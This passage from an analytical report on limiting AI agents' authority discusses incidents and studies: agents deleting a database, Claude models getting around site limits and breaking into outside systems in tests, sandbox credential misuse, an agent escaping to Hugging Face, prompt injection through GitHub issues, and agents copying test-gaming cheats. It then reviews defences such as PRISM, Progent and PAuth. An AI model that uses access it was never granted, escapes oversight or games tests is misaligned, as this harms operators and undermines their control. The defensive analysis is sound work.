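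Railway, Amazon and Replit all responded mainly by changing what an agent or engineer could access or undo. They may have chosen these changes only because they could make them quickly, so the choice doesn't necessarily mean that permissions were the main problem. Railway, for example, can change its deletion rules within a week, but it cannot retrain Claude.

The three accidents also don't show how often agents cause such damage. The PocketOS accident became known because the company's founder wrote about it. Nobody has counted the agents that found a powerful token and didn't use it, or the companies that repaired the damage without making it public.

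### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Companies that develop models can search far more runs than their customers can. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions the company found in its tests of Claude and its staff's use of it. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

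Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic informed the White House and each agency involved. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders have to rely largely on its judgement of how serious the actions were. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

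In the PocketOS case, Railway's token permitted the deletion, but in some of these cases Claude obtained data that a website was supposed to withhold. Administrators will underestimate what an agent can do if they count a restriction as a limit when the model can get around it.

Anthropic considers these actions significantly less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

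In these incidents, as in the PocketOS deletion, models used access that nobody had intended them to have. Their instructions encouraged the false belief that they were in a simulation, where an attack would harm nobody, but this belief cannot fully explain what they did. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still carried out the attack, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

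Anthropic also notes that the models never departed from the exercise they had been set, made no attempt to hide their actions, and in some cases tried to stop the task. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This seems reasonable for break-ins, but the milder actions in the October report came partly from internal use rather than tests.

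Finding the incidents took several attempts. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and turned up three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed these in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

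Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful accident rate, because most of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system. A useful rate would count only the runs in which the model could reach one.

Anthropic has also looked for cases where models got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model in Anthropic's recent internal evaluations broke through the sandbox's boundary to reach off-limits resources outside it. Models did make use of several mistakes staff had made in configuring the sandboxes, but this did not compromise any outside system.

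### Credentials from outside the sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a test in which it deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether models took advantage. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for the new Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

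This test resembles the PocketOS accident more closely than ToolPrivBench does, because it covers credentials that nobody gave the model. It also helps separate the effects of a model's behaviour from those of its permissions. If the sandbox had the same weaknesses for each model, the roughly 13-fold difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 must come from the models. ToolPrivBench also found a 25-fold difference between Qwen3-8B and Claude 4.6 Sonnet when both had the same tools. A company that cannot narrow an agent's access can therefore still reduce its risk a good deal by choosing a different model.

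The low rate for Mythos 5.2 may partly reflect its ability to recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the model's system card. Anthropic's automated audit found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

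If Mythos 5.2 also recognised 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios as tests, and left the outside credentials alone in all of those, its lapses would all fall in the other 57 per cent, where the rate would be 5.4 per cent (3.1 ÷ 0.57). That is higher than the published 3.1 per cent but far below the 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This estimate is rough because the 43 per cent comes from the audit, which used different scenarios, and a sandbox with obvious holes may look more like a test than most of them did.

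Anthropic built these scenarios to tempt the model, so the rates should be much lower in everyday work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs from the model). It found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. These figures include only what the monitoring detected, and an agent may produce dozens of completions in one task. At rates just below these, a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could have nearly 100 evaded restrictions and one or two unauthorised transfers every day.

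## What changes when a model runs unattended inside a pipeline?

In the earlier example, an employee corrected the assistant's draft before sending it. A pipeline usually passes its model's output straight to another program. Even if the model works just as well there, a mistake that the employee would have noticed can reach a customer, a database or a released product overnight.

Software developers already run agents this way. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,938 active GitHub repositories for coding agents in workflows, GitHub's name for its pipelines. It found them in 6,345 (3.2 per cent), though some of these repositories had since removed them. Of the 9,265 agent workflows still present in October 2026, about 38 per cent reviewed proposed code, about 34 per cent sorted incoming reports and only about 6 per cent wrote code. The counts come from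 workflow files, so they show what developers set up, not how often the workflows ran.

### Delivering software

A software pipeline tests code, builds it and releases it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe a simplified version of a workflow from the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It labels new issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for features:

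1. A member of the public opens an issue, which starts the workflow.
2. A labelling job loads the API key for the model. It puts the issue's title and text into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions, so the model reads outside material at this point.
3. The model produces a list of labels, which the workflow saves.
4. An editing job, which has permission to change issues, reads the list and applies the labels.

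The editing job runs no model and never reads the issue's text, but a stranger's words can still affect its actions through the list. A wrong label does little harm, but a workflow with the same structure could pass a model's output to a job that merges code or publishes a release.

Wang and colleagues analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed 496 (3.7 per cent) in which an outsider could exploit such a path. They judged this from the workflows' design, so the figure doesn't count real attacks. They also examined 1,033 ready-made components that GitHub lists as AI-assisted or that turned up in searches. Only 21 let a developer control who may trigger them, but 301 of the components did not use a language model, and developers can write the restriction into the workflow instead. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the agent workflows started by issues or comments restrict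 who can trigger them.

These pipelines hold the valuable secrets that a release needs: logins for cloud services, keys that sign software, and tokens that publish it. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the attackers' program ran in more than 1,800 of them, about 3 per cent, and took build secrets and cloud credentials. The theft didn't depend on an AI agent, but an agent that can run commands in such a pipeline works in the same environment as these kinds of secrets.

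### Moving and transforming data

A data pipeline copies records from one system to another and changes them on the way. Suppose the company with 2,000 customers uses one to pay the refunds its support staff have promised. At 2 a.m., a scheduler starts the run and loads a key for the ticket system, an API key for the model, and the password for a data warehouse (a database for reports and analysis). The program fetches the day's tickets. The model reads what customers and staff wrote and produces a customer number and an amount for each refund, which the program writes to a warehouse table. At 6 a.m., a payment program with its own bank credential reads the table and pays the refunds.

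The model has no permission to pay anyone, but it determines how much the payment program pays. If it turns "£40.00" into 4,000, the payment program receives a valid number in the right column. Conventional software often fails when text is in an unexpected form, which stops the run and alerts someone. A model nearly always produces something plausible, so a format check won't catch the error. A rule that holds back refunds above £200 would catch this error, but not a £40 refund that should have been £14.

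### Training and testing models

*Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine-learning pipelines, describes the usual stages, in which a company collects and cleans data, then trains, tests, approves, deploys and monitors a model. The data may come from scraped websites or crowds of contributors.

Suppose the company retrains a small model every week to sort its tickets, and has a large language model label the new examples. The run starts by loading credentials for the data store and rented computers, and near the end it loads another to publish the finished model. The large model reads customers' tickets, and its labels become training data. The small model's test scores then determine whether it can be used.

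A wrong label is harder to undo than a wrong refund. Correcting the label after training doesn't change the small model, so the company has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. The survey describes a check before release that combines automatic tests with manual review, so a person may see the result before customers do. But if the large model also labelled the test examples, the small model can score well by repeating the large model's mistakes, and a reviewer who looks only at the scores will not notice them.

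The survey also cites research by IBM's security team showing that, on widely used machine-learning platforms, someone with valid credentials could corrupt training data, steal models, and get into production pipelines and data lakes, where companies keep large amounts of raw data. An agent needs some of those credentials to run experiments. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, an agent OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

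### Working without a user

A pipeline has no signed-in employee, so only its service account's permissions limit what it can access, and its results may go to people with fewer permissions than that account. For example, suppose someone extends the refund pipeline to write a summary of every ticket to a table that all sales staff can read. Account managers will then see legal disputes that the company hides from them, even if the model makes no mistakes.

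Several jobs often share one service account, because each new account needs an owner, a password and a review. The shared account needs every permission that any of the jobs needs. If one job deletes expired records and another uses a model to sort complaints, the model's job can delete records too.

Outsiders have more control over a pipeline than over an assistant. An employee decides when to open the assistant and what to ask, but when a new ticket starts a pipeline run, the customer who files it chooses the time and supplies the text. An attacker can try prompt injection at any hour and file another ticket after each failure.

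Rare mistakes also become regular when an agent runs often enough. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action in every 10,000 runs on average. An employee who used it 20 times a day would see a harmful action about once every 500 working days, or roughly two years. A pipeline that ran it 5,000 times a day would produce one about every two days. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 39 per cent on a given day (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) and about 71 per cent over the roughly 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning.

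Errors are correlated across runs because the runs share a model, a prompt and often the same faulty input. If a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the agent may misread 3,000 of them in one night and then make no mistakes for months. The average error rate would be the same if those mistakes were scattered over the whole period, but scattered mistakes call for checks on individual results, whereas the company would need to stop a bad run early.

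Pipelines also retry steps that appear to have failed. Suppose the payment program sends 5,000 refunds a day, and the bank's confirmation gets lost once in every 1,000. If the program sends those refunds again, five customers a day receive their money twice. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. But a model's second attempt may differ from its first, with a slightly different amount or another choice of tool. If the model also generates a new payment number, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. The program around the model can avoid this by taking the number from the ticket.

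Finally, an error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. The refund pipeline finishes reading tickets before dawn, and the payment program uses the results at six. If the finance team starts work at nine, any mistaken refunds will have gone out three hours before anyone can check the table. By then, the day's sales report and a cash forecast may have used the same figures, and they would have to be corrected separately.

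Some features of a pipeline can make it safer than an assistant if developers use them. A pipeline that only sorts complaints does the same job every night, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs, which is impossible for a general assistant. GitHub also runs each job on a new virtual machine and gives each workflow a temporary token.

### What the 99.8 per cent figure measures

The study of GitHub workflows that Parkinson and colleagues (2026) cite is several years old. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, which the researchers found through records of activity from 2019 to July 2021. It reported that 99.8 per cent of the workflows were over-privileged, meaning that a workflow could both read from and write to its repository when, in the researchers' view, it should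 only have been able to read.

The figure mostly reflects GitHub's default setting, which gave every workflow write access unless a developer added a line to restrict it. Only 900 workflows (0.2 per cent) had their permissions set at all, and 62 per cent of those were read-only. Developers had had little time to set permissions, because GitHub introduced the option in April 2021, about three months before the study's activity records end (GitHub, 2021).

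Koishybayev and colleagues argue that most pipelines do not need to change the code they build. That is reasonable as a general rule, but they did not check what each workflow needed. They also found the repositories by looking for activity by GitHub's automation account, so their sample favours repositories where workflows did more than read. Some of the 99.8 per cent must have needed some write permission.

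Their more worrying findings were that a workflow kept its write access even when a comment on an issue had started it, and that every step could read all the secrets the workflow used, including those meant for other steps. An agent in one step would have had the same access.

GitHub (2023) has since made tokens read-only by default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts, but left existing organisations and repositories as they were. A new repository in an old organisation inherits the organisation's setting, which may still allow writing. In June, GitHub (2023) wrote that a significant number of workflows still had full write access without needing it.

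No equally broad figure exists for agent workflows today. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 19 per cent of agent workflows started by issues or comments declare their token's permissions. The other 81 per cent use the repository's default, which could be read-only or read-write, so they are not necessarily over-privileged. Still, their developers rely on a setting that may predate the agent.

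### The unauthorised Cline release

Limiting a token's permissions does not always limit what an agent can do. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, added an AI assistant to its GitHub pipeline in December 2025 to sort incoming issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the assistant by opening an issue, and the assistant could run commands on its host machine. The assistant's token let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code.

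However, the assistant's workflow shared a cache (saved files that make later runs faster) with the nightly release workflow, which had the tokens for publishing Cline's software. Someone who took control of the assistant through a prompt injection in an issue could therefore reach those tokens, even though the assistant had no permission to publish.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. The company did not deal with the report until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the assistant's workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. When the company checked npm's management page, it showed no active tokens, but the exposed token still worked.

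On 17 February, an unknown party used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) gives a figure of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one developer or automated build can download a package several times. Cline found no malicious code in the release and no access to users' data, but the same token could have been used to publish a harmful release.

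The AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* treats the assistant as the attacker's entry point. Cline's account explains how someone could have obtained the token through the assistant, but does not identify who did so or when.

The assistant's narrow permissions gave some protection, since Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source code. An administrator checking only the assistant's token would have expected defaced issues at worst. But the assistant's effective authority also included whatever it could influence through the cache, which no list of its permissions would have shown.

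### Harmless permissions that combine

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such connections before anything goes wrong. In this theory, one agent can influence another if it can write to something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Let *A*(*U*) be the actions that agent *U* has permission to take, and let *V*₁, *V*₂, …, *V*ₙ be the agents it can influence, directly or through others. Its effective autonomy is then

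*A*(*U*) ∪ *A*(*V*₁) ∪ *A*(*V*₂) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*V*ₙ).

In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests the release of a restricted item and another decides on the request. The requesting agent can add evidence to a review queue. The deciding agent reads that evidence and records a decision, which gives the requesting agent access to the item. Both agents need their permissions, and neither can release the item to itself. But the requesting agent can shape the evidence for its own approval, so an error or an injected instruction in that evidence can affect the decision.

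In another example, a finance agent handles wire transfers and can write to a queue that authorises software signing. A release agent reads the queue and the list of what goes into the next release. The finance agent has no permissions in the engineering department, but it can authorise a step in a software release by writing to the queue.

Parisel measures how far an agent's permissions spread across a company. The distance between two resources is

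*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth in the company's structure of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. Two sensitive resources (*F* = 1.75) within the finance department, at depth 2, are 1.75/32 ≈ 0.055 apart. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, the smallest unit that contains both is the operations division, at depth 1, and the distance is 1.75/8 ≈ 0.219. The finance agent's own permissions span 0.055. With the release agent's permissions included, the span is four times as wide.

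Both agents pass an individual review because each is within the example's limit of 0.5 for any one agent. The pair still raises a concern under the theory because one agent can influence the other across departments and the queue controls access to the release.

A flagged connection needs review but may not be dangerous. The release agent's program might check every queue entry against a list of approved releases, so that a bad entry would do nothing, but the theory can't represent how well such a check works. Its distance measure also ignores the kind of operation, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. Parisel tests the idea only on an invented company. A real company would first have to map the resources and permissions that the calculation needs. If dozens of agents share a message queue, the calculation could then flag so many pairs that reviewers stop reading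 them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share files can also copy each other's bad methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One test for each problem contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

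Working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. The main comparisons were:

| What came before | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% | An empty record on the earlier problem | 32% |
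| Notes from another agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | Notes from an agent that had seen an empty record | 32% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbours | 2% |

In one experiment, catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

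These results apply most directly to software pipelines where several agents work on the same code and an automatic test decides what to accept. If one agent uses a trick to get past a faulty test, the trick enters the repository as accepted code, and later agents will read it. A team can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the agents, as Vaid suggests. Removing rejected code from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

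The rates would probably be much lower in ordinary work, because most tests in a working pipeline are correct, while every problem in the experiments had a test that honest code could not pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, however, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, which is how many real pipelines work.

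The experiments apply less to the refund pipeline. Its model handles each ticket separately and never sees how another agent dealt with one, so it has nothing to copy. Many pipeline jobs also start with a fresh agent, and in the experiments the effect of an earlier cheat nearly disappeared when a fresh agent received only notes. That effect would matter more in a pipeline that carries the whole conversation from one task to the next. Even persistent contact did not always spread cheating to new work. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

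How the agents behaved depended heavily on the model. All five OpenAI models in the study, including gpt-5.6-luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company would do better to test the agents in its own pipeline than to rely on either ranking.

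## Can a model's authority be cut down to fit each task?

To limit an agent to the access its task requires, a company has to work out what that access is and block everything else. Services can already block requests. Listing what to allow is harder, because the access a general assistant needs changes with each instruction and sometimes halfway through a task. Researchers have built several systems that write these lists automatically. They have mostly tested these systems on simulated email, banking and office software, where they can count blocked attacks exactly but the tasks are tidier than real work.

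### Narrower credentials

Some services already let a company narrow an agent's access. A GitHub application, for example, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions, according to Parkinson and colleagues. But a program can do a lot in an hour. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so a time limit would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it. Short lifetimes help most against old tokens left in files and stolen tokens that a thief tries to use later. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a company also needs a system to manage the tokens, and that narrow scopes can complicate the work.

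Giving each agent its own identity doesn't by itself reduce the agent's authority. An agent is no safer with a new account if that account has an old administrator's role. A separate identity also hides from the service which user the agent is acting for, so the ticket system in the earlier example could not stop an account manager from seeing legal disputes.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can fix that. The agent's program sends one token to the authorisation server and receives another for the next service. Ganesan explains that the exchange covers both the actor making the request and the subject it acts for. A ticket system that supported this could identify both the assistant and the employee, and could hide the legal disputes itself.

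The method works less well when one agent delegates to another. Prakash (2026) argues in *AIP* that each exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain, and that only the authorisation server can narrow it. Prakash proposes a token to which every agent in the chain adds a signed block. Each block can reduce the permissions in the previous one but not extend them, so a main agent could limit its own token to one ticket before passing it to a sub-agent. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks and added 2.35 milliseconds to a run with several agents, less than 0.1 per cent of the total time. It cannot stop a misled agent from misusing the permissions it was given.

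Ordinary access tokens work for anyone who has a copy. A newer kind works only with a cryptographic key that the client holds. If Drift's tokens had been this kind, with the keys in secure hardware, the thieves could not have used the copied tokens on their own computers. They might still have used the tokens from inside Drift's cloud environment while they had access to it.

A credential broker keeps secrets away from the agent by storing the keys itself and attaching them to the agent's requests, so there is no key file for the agent to find. In a larger company, the identity provider can also act as a kind of broker, deciding which applications an agent may reach and arranging the tokens. Ganesan reports that MCP uses this arrangement for companies that want to manage authorisation centrally, but notes that it depends on the user's login session and provides no evidence about the agent's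 key or the machine it runs on. Vaults and proxies still hold secrets that work for anyone who steals them.

Ganesan's own design, not yet fully built, keeps the keys in secure hardware and requires a person to sign a statement of what the agent may do. The program around the model determines which website each signature is valid for, so injected text cannot make the agent log in to an impostor's site. But a broker only prevents a secret from being read. If an attacker misleads an agent into making a permitted request, the broker will still attach the secret to it.

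### Showing the model fewer tools

A program can limit an agent by leaving tools off the list it sends to the model, since a model can't request a tool it has no information about. The program must also refuse calls to unlisted tools, and the agent must have no other route to them, such as a command line. Otherwise the agent can still use the credential behind a hidden tool.

AgenTRIM, a system that Betser, Bose and colleagues published in 2026, restricts the list at each step of a task. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, choose the list before the work starts, and find out which tools a task needs by taking them away:

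1. PRISM runs tasks in a sandbox, removes some tools, resets everything and runs the tasks again. It does this 512 times for each set of test tasks.
2. From the results, it trains a model to predict whether a task would succeed with any given selection of tools.
3. It groups similar tasks into roles, between six and seven on average, and trims each role's tools to limit what an attacker could reach.
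4. When a user makes a request, PRISM picks a role from the wording. If it is unsure, it grants only the tools that the two likeliest roles share and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8 per cent of sessions.

The necessity of a tool is the difference that removing it makes:

Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it).

One test agent had 47 tools and was asked to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93 to 5 per cent without the tool for reading files, and to 8 per cent without the tool for creating reports. The agent ran terminal commands in 31 per cent of runs, but removing the terminal made no measurable difference because the agent read a copy of the logs instead. An administrator who removed only the permissions the agent didn't use would have kept the terminal, the most dangerous of the three tools.

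Across 325 tasks, PRISM reduced the average number of available tools from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100 to 15.9 per cent. Agents completed 78.2 per cent of tasks with PRISM and 79.4 per cent with every tool available. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21), though the test doesn't rule out a small real drop in completion.

Luo and colleagues define blast radius as the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from one compromised tool by passing each tool's output to the next. This is narrower than the definition a company would use after a theft, because a tool that reads one customer's file counts the same as one that reads every customer's file. PRISM could remove 37 of an assistant's 47 tools and still leave it with a ticket search that covers all 2,000 customers.

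The method also depends on the sandbox resembling the real system and on future tasks resembling past ones. On the set with the most tools, success fell to 71.3 per cent and the blast radius rose to 23.6 per cent. The map of which tools lead to which others missed seven cases, all involving a credential passed along in ordinary sentences, as happens when people paste passwords into tickets. The tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

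Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a gate that hides risky tools from an agent until their use is both necessary and authorised. If the task is to reply to an email, the sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the task is only to summarise the email, the tool never appears. They tested the gate with 100 tools and an artificial agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. Every injection succeeded when all the tools were visible, but none succeeded with the gate in place. The gate also worked with seven real models.

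The result follows from the set-up, since an agent can't use a tool that the program has withheld. The defence depends on attackers being unable to open the gate, and it failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the authorisation. In their test, opening the original email is enough to confirm the recipient, because the address comes from the message's metadata. That works for a reply to a known colleague, but it would confirm a stranger who writes to a support address too. The gate also doesn't check how the agent uses a tool once it is visible, so a misled agent could send a customer's file to the confirmed recipient.

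### Checking every call against rules

A program can also leave the tools visible and check each call before running it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a policy, a list of rules about tool names and their inputs. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The program blocks any call that matches no rule. No language model takes part in the check, so injected text can't make it allow a call the rules forbid.

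Since nobody can write a new policy by hand for every request, a language model drafts it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. These add new powers, so they need approval.
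3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule to that one recipient. This removes powers, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes a rule that allows this, the new rule needs approval.

A logic program called an SMT solver checks whether a policy update is a narrowing, meaning that the new policy allows only calls the old one already allowed. A narrowing can take effect automatically, but an update that allows any new call needs approval.

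Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks and injections, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another test set, ASB. Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

The approvals are the weak point because the solver cannot tell a legitimate extension from a malicious one. In the example, both come from the text of an email, and the solver can establish only that each adds something. A company can have a person decide on each extension. It can also refuse them all, which would have stopped Alice's list at step 2, or approve them all, which would have let the inbox be sent out at step 4.

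Rules can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a version of Progent that relied more on handwritten policies, and calls writing them error-prone. It also notes that Progent checks an agent's tool calls but not its answers. Progent therefore can't stop an agent from giving an employee the wrong bank account in a chat reply.

Luo and colleagues compared Progent with PRISM, writing Progent's policies themselves from its documentation:

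| | All tools | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Average number of usable tools | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| High-risk tools within an attacker's reach | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

The 20.5 per cent that Luo and colleagues measured for Progent is far above the 1.0 per cent its developers measured, although both tests used AgentDojo's injections. Luo and colleagues, who had an interest in a good result for PRISM, counted any high-risk action and used policies that covered a whole class of tasks, whereas Progent's developers had a model write a policy for each request. Still, the gap suggests that a company's protection would depend heavily on who writes the rules. A company could use both systems, since PRISM chooses the tools before a session and Progent checks the calls during it.

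### Deriving permission from the request

Progent's check takes place next to the agent. Sharma and colleagues move it to the services that the agent calls, so that a bank does not have to trust the agent at all. In their system, PAuth, the user's request is itself the permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000:

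1. The user signs the text of the request, and the card company and the bank each receive a copy.
2. A language model at the bank translates the request into a short program. From this the bank works out which call to expect, namely a transfer to the card company of the balance divided by four, provided the balance is above $1,000.
3. The agent asks the card company for the balance. The answer is $1,200, with a digital signature that the agent cannot forge.
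4. The agent requests a transfer of $300 and attaches the signed balance. The bank checks the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, the bank asks the user whether to go ahead. Permission ends with the task.

The test used 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634, in the sense that the service asked the user about each one, so the protection depends on the user answering correctly. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run without asking the user anything, and all 100 after the researchers reworded the other 29.

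The 29 tasks were vague or referred to something outside the request. In one, the agent had to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" and look in a message for the details. The reworded version specified the colleague, her address and the two channels. In practice the agent would do this rewording, and the user would check it before signing. This brings back some of the original danger, because an attacker who tampered with the message could get a false address into the reworded task. PAuth highlights such details, but Sharma and colleagues have to assume that the user reviews every task carefully.

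Services would also have to change substantially. Each would need its own language model and would see the full text of the request, including parts that concern other companies. The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a company could run a proxy for services that don't take part, but the proxy would hold the OAuth tokens, and anyone who broke into it could use them.

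### Leasing extra authority

The systems described so far decide whether an agent may have a permission. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, under which the agent also incurs a penalty for each extra permission for as long as it holds it. Nobody has tested the idea yet. The figures below come from a worked example with settings chosen for illustration.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can lease more, up to an outer limit set by its owner, and each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. Read access uses 1 unit a minute, write access 3 and administrative access 9. More powerful permissions also have shorter leases, with 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. When a lease ends or the budget runs out, the agent loses the extra permissions.

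Some combinations are forbidden at any price. The example uses the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should not combine untrusted input, private data and the power to change things or communicate outside. The price of everything the agent leases rises as it approaches that combination. If *p* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already holds, the multiplier is

*s* = 1/(1 − *p*).

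With one of the three properties, *p* is 1/3 and *s* is 1.5. With two, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and a separate check refuses the request before the system calculates a price.

In the example, the coding assistant already has one property because it reads public issues, which anyone can write. To fix a failing build, it leases permission to read the code of a public repository, at 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to that repository would add the second property and raise the price of the two permissions together to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that takes the price into account leases only read access for six minutes, then adds write access for another six, at a price that a surcharge for repeated requests has raised to 14 units a minute. It spends 93 units in total, compared with 240 if it had leased both permissions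 for 20 minutes at the start.

Parkinson and colleagues also follow an agent that obeys an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent leases access to eight private repositories before the price gets too high, and holds each for 11 to 18 minutes. The budget does not prevent the theft, since a program can copy a repository in much less time. The attack fails because publishing the code would complete the forbidden combination. They accept that the budget has this limit, and advise owners to forbid irreversible actions outright or require approval for each use.

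The guarantees also assume that the system issues every credential the agent can use. It would not have issued the token in PocketOS's file, so the deletion would not have counted against the agent's budget. An attacker who can't steal anything could still stop the agent's legitimate work by making it waste its budget.

### Getting models to choose narrower tools

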